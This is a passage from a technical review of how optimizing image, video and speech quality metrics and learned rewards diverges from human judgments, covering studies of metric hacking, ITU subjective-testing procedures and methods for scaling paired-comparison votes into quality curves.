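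In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) ran a larger search on 618 videos and then surveyed viewers. The most effective method adjusted contrast separately in small regions of each frame. The team reports that it raised VMAF by 63%; the median gain in their search was 50%, and the largest on a single video was 219%. Combining brightness correction with sharpening also raised VMAF NEG, by 6% on average and by up to 24%.

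In the viewing test, 114 people made 1,584 choices between versions of six videos. They preferred the original to an altered version in 58.3% of cases, although the alterations had raised VMAF by 46% on average. Viewers liked the combination of brightness correction and sharpening least.

Viewers preferred one altered version to the original. This version used tone mapping, which compresses the range of brightness in a picture, and it raised VMAF about as much as the least popular version did. The increase in VMAF therefore did not indicate which change viewers would like and which they would dislike.

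Viewers' preference for tone mapping makes it harder to use their judgments as the gold standard. Video compression is supposed to reproduce the original, and changing the brightness makes the copy less faithful even if it is more attractive. Viewers who preferred the tone-mapped video were therefore choosing higher quality if "quality" means what they enjoy, but a distortion if it means fidelity. Siniukov and colleagues conclude that codec comparisons also need metrics of similarity to the original, because people tend to choose the most beautiful picture.

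### Networks trained on eleven image metrics

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) reported the most systematic experiment with images, and one of the oldest, in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*. They first tested 17 metrics that compare a picture with an original. Starting from random noise or a heavily compressed picture, they changed the pixels step by step to improve the score. This should recover the original, since the original should have the best possible score. With many of the metrics, the final picture looked worse than the starting point, even though its score was much better.

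The team attributes this to the metrics reducing each picture to a smaller set of features and comparing only those. Very different pictures can have the same features and get the same score, so the optimization doesn't favor the one that looks right.

They kept eleven metrics, leaving out those that had done badly in this test or were too similar to others. They used each metric to train a network for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small pictures and compressing pictures. All 44 networks had first been trained to minimize the mean absolute error, the average difference between pixel values. This error was also one of the eleven metrics, so the experiment showed whether a more sophisticated metric could improve on a very simple one.

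In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored higher on that metric than the networks trained on the other ten. Twenty-five people then compared the results in 4,400 pairs, with at least five people judging each pair. They saw the original between the two pictures and could take as much time and zoom in as far as they wanted.

Training on many of the sophisticated metrics produced pictures that people liked less than those from training on mean absolute error. MS-SSIM, a widely used refinement of SSIM, predicts ratings in the standard datasets far better than mean absolute error does, but as a training target it had no statistically significant advantage in any of the four tasks. Three metrics that rely heavily on local brightness gradients produced ripples around edges, and another metric, VIF, exaggerated contrast. VIF is a component of VMAF, which may partly explain why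 contrast changes raise VMAF scores.

Optimizing for LPIPS or DISTS, two metrics built on neural networks, gave the best results in every task except noise removal. In those three tasks, the two metrics' rankings of the eleven networks also matched people's rankings most closely, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, while no other metric exceeded 0.60. Ding and colleagues designed DISTS, but the human comparisons were blind to the metric, and LPIPS, which came from another group, did almost as well.

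The two metrics' success in that experiment did not make them safe to optimize. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained a separate small network for each of four metrics to alter pictures before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score higher on that metric. They then had 531 people compare the compressed pictures with and without the alterations.

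| Metric used for training | Pairs in which the metric favoured the altered picture | Pairs in which people favoured the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

The two studies differ in their tasks, networks and use of compression, so it isn't clear why LPIPS and DISTS did well in one and badly in the other. A good result with one method of optimization does not guarantee a good result with another.

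Siniukov and colleagues also checked whether other metrics would reveal the manipulation. Most did. SSIM and a simple pixel-based measure revealed it best, though both match human judgments too poorly to measure quality. DISTS did not reveal it when the network had been trained on LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. This is another case of metrics sharing errors, and here human votes confirmed that the pictures had become worse.

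### Why accuracy on a fixed dataset is not enough

Developers usually choose a metric by how well it agrees with people on an existing dataset, which contains only flaws that its makers added or that earlier systems produced. Optimizing the metric can lead to high-scoring outputs with other flaws, on which nobody has measured the metric's errors. High agreement on the dataset therefore does not show that the metric will still agree with people after training.

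*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) first tested speech quality predictors against existing listener ratings. On a dataset of older systems with many audible flaws, SCOREQ was the most accurate, matching listeners' preferences in 91% of pairs, compared with 68% for DNSMOS. The team then used each predictor as the reward for training a text-to-speech model, and 30 people made 300 comparisons of the resulting speech.

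The team used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings like those used in chess. The original model was rated 2,098 and the one trained on DNSMOS 2,010, a difference within the uncertainty of about 100 points on each rating. The model trained on SCOREQ was rated only 1,675, and its speech had degenerated into padding. SCOREQ was thus by far the worse reward, although it was the more accurate predictor. With so few comparisons, DNSMOS may still have done moderate harm, and no reward clearly improved on the original model.

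*Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) found that the metric CVVDP was the best overall at predicting how people rated compressed images. But when *HoOPOE* (2026) optimized holographic images for CVVDP, the images scored high and could still look visibly degraded.

Optimization can also make a shared metric unreliable. The organizers of a 2026 competition on isolating one speaker's voice in a conversation had planned to rank entries partly by DNSMOS OVRL, a version of DNSMOS that rates overall quality. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* that some entries had unusually high scores that did not match how they sounded. The organizers collected human ratings for the top five entries in each part of the competition. Among the systems that could process a whole recording at once, OVRL correlated at only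 0.18 with these ratings, compared with 0.47 for an older version of DNSMOS that entrants did not seem to have targeted. The organizers made the older version the official metric, but its advantage may disappear in the next competition if entrants start training on it.

In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained the same kind of attacker against four speech quality predictors. It succeeded on 90% of recordings for NISQA, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. An attack counted as successful if it raised the predicted score while at least one of several other automatic measures got worse. For the attacks on the fourth predictor, SSL-MOS, the team checked the damage with UTMOS and DNSMOS, whose scores barely fell. Because the team ran no listening test, the percentages show how easily a score can be inflated but provide little evidence of how bad the speech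 would sound.

### An early test of image rewards

Similar tests of learned rewards for text-to-image generators came later. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), an early example, introduced the TIA2 benchmark of 27,500 pictures made from 550 prompts. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt.

On the benchmark, reward models trained on human preferences had particular trouble with counting. For prompts such as "three deer", ImageReward scored a matching picture above a non-matching one about 66% of the time and PickScore about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues reached 81% with a method that compares a picture's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as one with a different number of deer.

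They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the corrected reward, and three annotators compared 60 sets of its pictures with those from the original generator and from generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore. When training imitated the highest-scoring pictures, the generator trained on the corrected reward won about twice as many comparisons as the others for matching the prompt, and its picture quality was similar or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, which optimizes the reward more strongly, its advantage in matching the prompt was even larger, but its pictures looked worse.

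Kim and colleagues suspect that the human labels contributed to the loss of picture quality. Annotators for TIA2 had been instructed to judge the match to the prompt first and to consider picture quality only if it was poor enough to affect the match. The team used these labels to tune the corrected reward, so training improved the match to the prompt at the expense of picture quality, which the annotators had mostly ignored. The final comparison revealed the loss only because raters judged picture quality separately.

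## Choosing the question, the panel and the test procedure

The TIA2 labels showed that a human panel measures only what researchers ask it about. Before collecting any ratings in a study of overoptimization, researchers have to decide what people will judge, who those people will be and how the test will run.

### Qualities that can turn at different points

The question "Which picture is better?" leaves raters to decide what "better" means. Researchers can also ask about something more specific:

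- Fidelity: how closely does a copy reproduce the original? This suits compression and noise removal.
- Realism: could this be a real photograph or recording?
- Appeal: how much do you like it?
- Match to the prompt: does the picture show what the user asked for?
- Absence of defects: are there extra fingers, warped objects, stripes or clicks?

The answers often diverge, as they did for tone-mapped video. A watercolour can be beautiful and flawless without being realistic.

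Optimization also changes these qualities at different speeds. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator on four scores at once: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Over 10,000 training steps, realism and aesthetics rose faster early on, while the other two rose more gradually. A reward model gave these scores, not people, but they suggest that a developer who stopped training when realism levelled off could miss further gains in matching the prompt.

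Training can improve one quality of a picture while making others worse. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, using pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. With the same sampling settings before and after training, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.70, while the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.46 and HPSv3 fell from 8.68 to 6.83. A panel that judged only the lettering might have found no turning point.

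A question about overall quality doesn't avoid the problem, because each rater then has to weigh the qualities against each other. Suppose a panel gave five versions of a generator these invented average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Match to the prompt | Absence of defects | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.50 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.80 |
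| Checkpoint 2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.90 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.80 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.55 |

The match never declines, while defects increase after checkpoint 1. With equal weights, quality peaks at checkpoint 2. It peaks at checkpoint 3 if raters care three times as much about the match, and at checkpoint 1 if they care three times as much about defects. The turning point therefore depends on how raters weight the two, and researchers cannot determine those weights if they collect only overall verdicts.

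It is safer to ask about each quality separately, add an overall question, and decide in advance which answer will define the turning point. Otherwise researchers can pick whichever question gives the result they expected. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which publishes the main standards for such tests, allows separate questions. Its standard for television pictures, BT.500, lets researchers define quality as a set of specific perceptual attributes (ITU, 2023).

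Raters also need to know what the grades mean. For the ratings that trained their reward model, Jin and colleagues wrote a description of each grade and illustrated it with 15 to 20 example pictures for each quality. A grade of 4 meant one or two subtle defects, and a grade of 3 meant more obvious errors in the main subject or a clearly visible loss of quality. Raters could use half grades to separate two pictures that fell under the same description.

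### Four rating procedures and what they cost

The rating procedure determines how small a difference people can detect and how many judgments they have to make. For example, a study might have ten checkpoints and 30 prompts, with each judgment taking 10 seconds.

In single-item category rating, the usual way to obtain a MOS, a rater sees or hears one item and gives it one of five grades, from "bad" to "excellent". Each rater in the example would make 300 judgments, which would take 50 minutes. Pinson's *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* describes a 2010 comparison of eight procedures that recommended this one, partly because it was quick and easy. It has since become the most popular. But the rater has nothing to compare the item with, so two slightly different pictures easily get the same grade. The grade also depends on what else appears in the session. Category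 rating can separate a healthy checkpoint from a collapsed one, but it's a poor choice for comparing neighbouring checkpoints.

In impairment rating, the rater sees the original together with the processed copy and grades the damage on a five-grade scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". Direct comparison reveals slight damage that a rater might otherwise miss, and an average grade of 4.5 marks the point where damage becomes visible. Each judgment requires looking at two items, and the scale has no grade for improvement. A viewer who prefers a sharpened copy to the original can report only how visible the change is. A scale from "much worse" to "much better" lets the viewer record that preference, and Fora Soft, a video-software company, recommends it when the processed copy might look better than the original.

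In a pairwise comparison, raters choose only which of two items is better. This makes the method good at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, so with 30 prompts each rater would make 1,350 comparisons, which is almost four hours of work. Comparing each later checkpoint only with the original reduces this to 270 comparisons, but it tests less directly whether quality fell between two late checkpoints. A single vote also gives the direction of a difference but not its size, so a barely visible improvement and a dramatic one both count as one win.

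MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", comes from audio testing. The listener hears a labelled original, switches freely between several versions of the same recording, and rates each one from 0 to 100. The hidden reference is an unlabelled copy of the original, and the anchor is a deliberately degraded version. A listener who gives the hidden reference a low rating either cannot hear the differences or isn't paying attention, and researchers can exclude that person's ratings. The anchor keeps the low end of the scale comparable between recordings. MUSHRA can measure fairly small differences between several systems at once, but listeners must concentrate, experienced listeners give the best results, and each screen can hold only a handful of versions. The listening test in *The PESQetarian* had a similar layout.

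Studies of image generators can borrow part of this design. Each set of pictures for a prompt can include one from the original generator and one from a checkpoint that has plainly collapsed, both unlabelled. A rater who likes the collapsed pictures as much as the others probably isn't looking carefully. The original generator's picture gives every set a common point of comparison, but it can't serve as the top of the scale, because training may have improved on it.

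### Who should judge, and how ITU runs a test

ITU requires at least 15 viewers for a test of television pictures, unless the chosen method has its own rule. An exploratory study may use fewer, but it must be labelled "informal". The viewers can be experts or non-experts, depending on the purpose, but they must not have gained detailed knowledge of the system by helping to develop it.

Panel sizes differ under other ITU standards. Pinson gives the minimum as 24 people for P.913, a standard for internet and mobile video. ITU merged P.913 into its multimedia standard P.910 in 2023, according to Fora Soft. The newest edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), dates from July and is so far available only to ITU members. Speech tests under P.800 often have only six or eight listeners per recording, but the MOS for a system averages the ratings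 of all its recordings, so the total number of ratings can still be large.

Before a test under BT.500, viewers read an eye chart and take a colour-vision test. The colour test would matter in a study of HPSv2, because optimizing for it led to oversaturated pictures. The researchers then explain the task and the grades, and show examples of the flaws likely to occur, using pictures that don't appear in the test.

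A session lasts half an hour at most. The first one begins with about five items whose ratings don't count, because raters need a few tries to settle on their standards. Later sessions begin with about three such items. The items appear in a random order that balances the effects of tiredness across conditions. If a study showed checkpoints in the order of training, raters would be most tired when they reached the latest ones and might rate them lower for that reason alone. Researchers can also repeat some items to check whether raters are consistent.

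Every published average needs a 95% confidence interval. For *N* raters whose grades have a standard deviation *S*, the interval extends 1.96 × *S*/√*N* on either side of the average. If we assume *S* is 0.8 grades, the interval is ±0.40 with 15 raters and ±0.32 with 24.

BT.500 also has rules for excluding erratic raters. Under the main one, researchers count how often a person's grade is far from the panel's average for the item, usually by more than two standard deviations. They exclude the person if this happens in more than 5% of ratings and the unusual grades fall on both sides of the average, with the difference between the number of high and low ones less than 30% of their total. Suppose 12 of someone's 200 ratings, or 6%, are unusual. If seven are too high and five too low, the difference is 17% of the total and the person is excluded. If all 12 are too high, the person stays. This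 makes sense, because a rater who is equally generous to every checkpoint doesn't change the comparison between them. ITU restricts the rule to small panels of non-experts, and researchers may apply it only once.

An alternative rule excludes people whose ratings correlate too weakly with the panel's averages. For single-item and impairment ratings, the threshold is 0.7, or lower if the whole panel is less consistent. In studies of overoptimization, this rule risks excluding a viewer who gives a late checkpoint unusually low ratings because they alone notice that it draws everyone with the same face. The main rule would keep this viewer, since their unusual ratings are all in the same direction. Researchers should therefore check what excluded raters objected to, and publish the results with and without them, as ITU requires.

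For tests with less control over conditions, BT.500 offers a method that excludes nobody. It estimates each rater's average bias and subtracts it, then gives less weight to raters whose corrected ratings are erratic. The weight is one divided by the variance, so a rater with twice the standard deviation counts a quarter as much.

ITU's P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (current edition June 2021), covers online tests in which people listen at home on their own devices. These tests can reach many more people than laboratory tests, but noise in a listener's room can mask the flaws researchers want to measure. ITU presents them as a complement to laboratory tests, not a replacement.

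### How small a difference a test can resolve

A researcher can't tell directly from a confidence interval for one picture whether two pictures differ. With the same assumed standard deviation of 0.8, a difference would have to be about 0.6 grades with 15 raters, 0.5 with 24 or 0.3 with 60 to be significant in a standard test. Pinson defines the resolution of a test more strictly, as the smallest MOS difference at which 95% of pairs are significantly different. That difference is larger than the one needed for a typical pair, because people disagree more about some items than others.

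Studies of checkpoints usually compare averages over many prompts, which improves the resolution. Adding prompts then often helps more than adding raters. Suppose the true difference between two checkpoints varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.6 grades, and individual ratings again have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 30 prompts and 15 raters, the 95% interval for the average difference is about ±0.24. Doubling either the raters or the prompts doubles the number of ratings, but doubling the raters narrows the interval only to ±0.23, while doubling the prompts narrows it to ±0.17. ITU similarly warns that with few test images, the spread of a system's ratings reflects differences between the images more than differences between people.

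A second laboratory may not get the same result. Pinson analysed 88 comparisons in which two laboratories had run the same test, and counted how often they ranked a pair of items in opposite orders although the difference was statistically significant. For well-run tests, this should happen in less than 0.31% of cases. A rate above 1% suggests that the laboratories differed in their method, their surroundings, how they ran the test or who took part.

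This is strong evidence that a careful human test is repeatable, but only for the order of clearly different items. If one laboratory finds a significant difference and the other finds none, the case doesn't count as a reversal, and this may well be the more common outcome with neighbouring checkpoints. Pinson also reports that the order of items and their relative distances should carry over between laboratories, while the MOS values may not. A rule such as "stop training when the MOS falls below 4" could therefore give different turning points in two equally careful laboratories.

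Once a panel has rated the outputs, researchers may want to check whether a cheaper automatic metric could replace the panel. P.1401 is ITU's guide to such comparisons. As Pinson describes it, researchers first fit a smooth curve that converts the metric's scores to the MOS scale. They then calculate the correlation, the typical error and the share of outliers, each with a measure of uncertainty.

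Correlation can mislead because it depends on how much of the quality scale the items cover. A metric tested on everything from excellent pictures to collapsed ones may correlate highly with people's ratings and still be unable to rank two neighbouring checkpoints. A low correlation among neighbouring checkpoints also doesn't prove that the metric has got worse. An alternative error measure in P.1401 accounts for the confidence interval of each MOS, so it avoids counting the panel's uncertainty as the metric's error.

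### Human tests in papers on image training

Most papers on training image generators rely mainly on automatic scores and add a small human test. Three recent human tests differ widely in size and in how carefully they were run.

| Paper | Size of the test | Raters | What they judged | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *GRPO-Guard* | 100 pairs on each of two tasks | Number not given | Image quality, match to the text, overall quality | The team's method and the standard one |
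| Jin and colleagues | 400 prompts | Professional annotators, number not given | Better, same or worse overall | The trained generator and its starting point |
| Han and colleagues | 30 prompts | One of the authors | Text accuracy, visual quality | The team's method and its baselines |

None of the three descriptions mentions an eyesight check, unscored practice items, a confidence interval or a rule for excluding raters, but the size of each test gives a rough idea of its precision. If each pair gets one vote and there are no ties, a model has to win 21 of 30 comparisons (70%) before the result differs significantly from chance. The threshold falls to 61% with 100 pairs and 55% with 400.

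The test in *Z-Reward* is the strongest of the three. The annotators didn't know which model had made each picture, and the prompts were varied. Jin and colleagues subtracted the share of losses from the share of wins and got a net preference of 41.3% for the trained model. Depending on the number of ties, that could mean about 71% wins and 29% losses, or 41% wins, no losses and 59% ties. With one verdict per prompt, the 95% interval would be about ±9 points in the first case and ±5 in the second, so the improvement is clear either way.

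But this result cannot show whether training went on too long. The annotators compared the finished model only with the starting model, and it could be better than that but worse than it was halfway through training. They also gave a single overall verdict, so we can't tell which of the four trained qualities improved. The team could have answered both questions with the same annotators and prompts by asking about each quality at three or four checkpoints.

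Wang and colleagues asked about three qualities separately, which is an advantage. Their method was clearly ahead in image quality and overall quality, but they don't claim this for the match to the text. However, their raters compared two trained models with each other, so the winner could still have been worse than the original generator. The test supports the claim that one method does less damage than the other, but it doesn't locate a turning point for either.

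Han and colleagues disclosed their procedure, including the exact instructions, allowed ties, and kept text accuracy separate from visual quality. But their test breaks ITU's rule against raters who helped develop the system. An author who has spent months looking at the outputs may recognize a method by its typical flaws, even without labels. The larger problem is that one person's taste affects every comparison, and adding prompts cannot average it out. Pinson classes engineers' own observations as "ad hoc evaluations", separate from formal tests. Such a result can help a team decide what to investigate next, but it is too weak to serve as a gold standard.

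Better tests can be run with modest resources. The user study in *GDRO* used a larger panel than the ITU minimum, and it covered the original generator and two checkpoints of one run.

### Where the standards fit generated pictures badly

It would be unfair to judge these papers by every rule in BT.500, because ITU wrote the standard for television, where engineers start with a good picture and want to know how much a camera, a codec or a transmission line has damaged it. An earlier edition, *Methodology for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (2012), distinguishes tests of a system at its best from tests of how well it keeps its quality under poor conditions. Both kinds are for systems meant to deliver a picture that already exists.

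A generated picture has no original, so evaluators cannot use impairment rating or the full version of MUSHRA. They also lack the flawless source that ITU considers crucial for stable results. A picture from the untrained generator is a poor substitute for an original, since the developer may have wanted a large change from it.

The content also changes from one checkpoint to another, whereas two compressed copies of a video show the same scene, so viewers can concentrate on the damage. Given the prompt "a dog on a beach", two checkpoints can produce different dogs, poses and weather, and a rater may simply prefer one of the dogs. P.910 is somewhat closer to this situation. The uses listed in its previous edition (ITU, 2023) include tests that cannot separate the effect of a device from that of the material, such as a comparison of videos that people shot on different phones.

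This difference justifies departing from the ITU's usual balance between the number of viewers and the number of pictures. BT.500 recommends at least 15 viewers, and at least four test scenes when the result depends on content. Generated pictures vary so much that a study needs far more prompts, but fewer votes per prompt are enough if they come from many people.

The ITU recommends training raters on examples of the likely flaws before the test. This works well for compression, where engineers know what to expect, but optimization can produce flaws that nobody has seen before. Raters who practise on duplicated limbs will look for duplicated limbs, and may pay less attention to a new problem such as identical faces. Jin and colleagues dealt with this in their annotation work by adding new cases to the example document as they appeared. In a test of checkpoints, though, changing the instructions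 halfway through would make the early and late ratings hard to compare. Researchers can instead study the outputs before writing the instructions, keep the instructions fixed during the test, and include a free-text box where raters can report anything odd.

The other rules, including those on independent raters, eyesight checks, random order, short sessions and confidence intervals, apply to generated pictures with little change. For example, 20 people with no part in the project could each compare two checkpoints on 60 of 400 prompts. Each prompt would then have votes from three different people. At 10 seconds per comparison, each person would need ten minutes, plus time for instructions and practice.

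## Turning comparisons into a scale of quality

A panel that compares checkpoints in pairs produces a table of votes. For example, checkpoint 2 might beat checkpoint 1 in 65 of 100 comparisons. A quality curve needs a single number for each checkpoint. Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, has had ways to calculate such numbers from paired comparisons since the 1920s.

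### Each judgement as a noisy draw

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that every item has a fixed underlying quality, which people perceive with some random error. The error covers both disagreement between people and changes in one person's opinion. In this model, someone comparing pictures A and B draws one noisy value for each and chooses the picture with the higher value.

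The most popular version of this model, Case V, assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every picture. If the underlying qualities are *a* and *b*, then

*P*(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*)/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The votes determine only differences in quality, so researchers set one item to zero. In a study of checkpoints, this would naturally be the original generator.

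The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength. If A has strength *s* and B has strength *t*, then

*P*(A beats B) = *s*/(*s* + *t*)

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described this model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Elo ratings use the same idea.

The two models give nearly the same results unless preferences are close to unanimous. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) explain in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that Bradley-Terry estimates slightly smaller differences than Case V for nearly even votes and larger ones for lopsided votes. If both scales assign a difference of 1 to a 75% preference, a 60% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.38 under Case V and 0.37 under Bradley-Terry. At 99%, the differences are 3.4 and 4.2.

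The assumption of equal spread matters more in a study of overoptimization, because raters may disagree more about a late checkpoint than an early one. If that disagreement doubled σ, a true difference of 1 would appear as 0.5, and the curve would understate the loss of quality.

### Noticeable and objectionable differences

The traditional unit for such scales is the just-noticeable difference (JND). *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the difference that people detect half the time. In a forced choice, people answer correctly when they detect the difference and guess correctly half the time when they don't, so 75% of the answers are correct.

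Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, argue that "just-noticeable difference" (JND) is a misleading name for a unit of quality. Suppose one copy of a photograph is blurred and another is noisy. Anyone can see that they differ, so they are several JNDs apart. But people may find them equally bad and split evenly when choosing the better one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore measure quality in just-objectionable differences (JODs). Two pictures are 1 JOD apart if 75% of choices favour the better one, so an even split puts the blurred and noisy copies 0 JODs apart.

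Raters don't need to see an original, because they usually have some idea of what a good picture looks like. This makes the JOD unit suitable for generated pictures. But a difference of 0 JOD can mean either that nobody sees a difference or that half the panel strongly prefers one picture and half strongly prefers the other.

### From preference rates to JODs

Setting σ to 1.4826 makes a 75% preference equal to 1 JOD. To convert any other preference rate *p*, researchers invert the Case V formula:

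difference in JOD = 1.4826 × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

For *p* = 0.60, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.253, so the difference is 0.38 JOD. For *p* = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.282, so the difference is 1.9 JOD. A rate of 50% gives a difference of zero, and lower rates give negative differences.

The same formula can convert Bradley-Terry strengths to JODs. In the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, the noise-removal systems trained with no, medium and high weight on PESQ had strengths of 0.534, 0.371 and 0.095.

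| Comparison | Calculation | Predicted preference for the first | Difference in JOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against medium | 0.534/(0.534 + 0.371) | 59% | 0.34 |
| Medium against high | 0.371/(0.371 + 0.095) | 80% | 1.23 |
| None against high | 0.534/(0.534 + 0.095) | 85% | 1.53 |

The medium weight therefore lowered quality by about a third of a JOD, and the step from medium to high lowered it by more than three times as much. The first two differences add up to 1.57 rather than 1.53 because the strengths come from one model and the conversion from the other. Dividing the natural log of the strength ratio by ln 3 avoids the mismatch and gives 0.33, 1.24 and 1.57.

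Elo ratings can also be converted to JODs, since a 75% win rate, or 1 JOD, corresponds to a gap of about 191 points. The 69 points that FLUX.2-dev gained on Arena equal about 0.36 JOD, or a 60% win rate.

### Why JODs suit a quality curve

A curve of MOS values can have a misleading shape. Men and colleagues point out that the grades are only ordered categories, so the step from "poor" to "fair" may not equal the step from "good" to "excellent". The scale is also bounded, so a rater who has given one picture the top grade can't grade a better one higher.

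Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, examined the top of the scale. They compared videos compressed to the point where 75% of viewers noticed no difference from a nearly lossless copy with versions one such step lower. Twenty people graded both sets on an impairment scale. After the grades were adjusted to set the reference at 5, the averages were 4.79 and 4.51. The 95% intervals overlapped, and a test on each video separated the two versions in only 7% of cases, so a grade of 4.7 could belong to either.

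These steps were small, though. In a forced choice, the 25% who notice a difference and half of the others would pick the better version. That makes 62.5%, or about 0.5 JOD, a difference that a pairwise test with 20 votes per video would usually miss too. MOS may work well enough in the middle of the scale. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) cites earlier studies that found a linear or almost linear relationship between MOS and scaled comparisons.

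A different problem is that win rates against the original generator saturate. A checkpoint wins 75% of comparisons if it is 1 JOD better than the original, 98% if it is 3 JOD better, and 99.7% if it is 4 JOD better. If quality fell from 4 JOD to 3, the win rate would drop by less than two percentage points, whereas a fall from 1 JOD to 0 would lower it by 25.

Converting a 98% win rate into JODs doesn't solve this, because a few votes either way change the result greatly. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that scaling becomes especially unreliable when items are more than 2 JOD apart. It is better to compare neighbouring checkpoints and add up the differences, as in this invented example:

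| Comparison | Votes for the later version | Change in JOD | Later version's quality relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and checkpoint 1 | 75% | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checkpoints 1 and 2 | 65% | +0.57 | 1.57 |
| Checkpoints 2 and 3 | 45% | −0.19 | 1.38 |
| Checkpoints 3 and 4 | 30% | −0.78 | 0.61 |

Quality peaks at checkpoint 2, although checkpoint 4 would still beat the original in about 66% of comparisons. In simulations with five items spaced 1 JOD apart, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that comparing only neighbours was more stable than comparing all pairs with the same total number of votes, and about as accurate, but errors add up along the chain of comparisons.

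Raters normally compare pictures made from the same prompt, so their votes don't show how pictures from different prompts compare. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) handles a similar problem by scaling each video separately and giving each video's undistorted reference a score of 10 JOD. A study of generators could assign the original generator's pictures a score of zero for each prompt. The curve would then show the average gain over the original generator, but not whether the original generator was any good.

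### Unanimous votes

If all 30 raters prefer B to A, the preference rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite difference. The true difference is finite, but these votes alone don't put an upper limit on it.

Leaving out unanimous pairs discards the clearest preferences and makes differences look too small. Another common remedy is to move half a vote to the losing side, so 30–0 becomes 29.5–0.5, or 3.2 JOD. With this method, 5–0 becomes 4.5–0.5, or only 1.9 JOD, so the estimated difference depends heavily on the number of raters.

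Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood, which finds the quality scores that make the full set of votes most probable. If B beats A by 27 votes to 3 and C beats B by 23 to 7, C is estimated to be about 3 JOD above A. At that distance, C would win all 30 votes against A about half the time, so a unanimous vote for C doesn't require an enormous difference in quality.

Maximum likelihood still fails if a collapsed checkpoint loses every comparison, because lowering its estimated quality always improves the fit to the votes slightly. It also tends to exaggerate quality differences when panels are small. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk reduce this bias with a prior, an added assumption that very large differences are unlikely. Priors need testing too, because in their simulations an alternative proposed by Tsukida and Gupta narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimates much less accurate.

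### Careless answers and ties

Some raters click without looking, especially online. In *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2019), 3,189 people signed up to compare pictures, and 54% failed an entry quiz of pairs with an obvious answer. Others were later removed for failing hidden questions of the same kind.

Random answers pull every preference towards 50% and shrink large differences most. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, a true preference of 60% becomes 59%, but a preference of 99% becomes 94%, which reduces the estimated difference from 3.4 JOD to 2.3. This flattens the curve and makes a severe collapse look moderate.

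The sign of this problem is that people make mistakes even on obvious pairs, such as those with a picture from a collapsed checkpoint. After excluding raters who often fail such pairs, researchers can add a lapse rate λ, the share of answers given at random, to the formula for the rest:

*P*(A beats B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × Φ((*a* − *b*)/σ)

Half of all random answers are correct by luck, so an error rate of 5% on obvious pairs suggests that λ is about 10%.

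Sincere raters may also see no difference, and researchers disagree on whether to offer them a third answer. In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (2023), Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues had 254 online workers judge which of two images contained more dots, with and without a "not sure" button. The button slightly lowered reported mental demand (a median of 75.0 out of 100 with it and 77.5 without), but not overall workload. When the team split the "not sure" answers equally between the two images, the results also matched the true dot counts better than those collected without the button.

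Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend against offering "unsure" as a third answer, because their simulations showed that splitting ties equally makes differences look too small. Suppose 46 of 100 raters choose A, 14 choose B and 40 are unsure. Splitting the ties gives A 66%, or 0.61 JOD. If the unsure raters had been forced to choose, 29 of them might have picked A on a faint impression, for a total of 75%, or 1 JOD.

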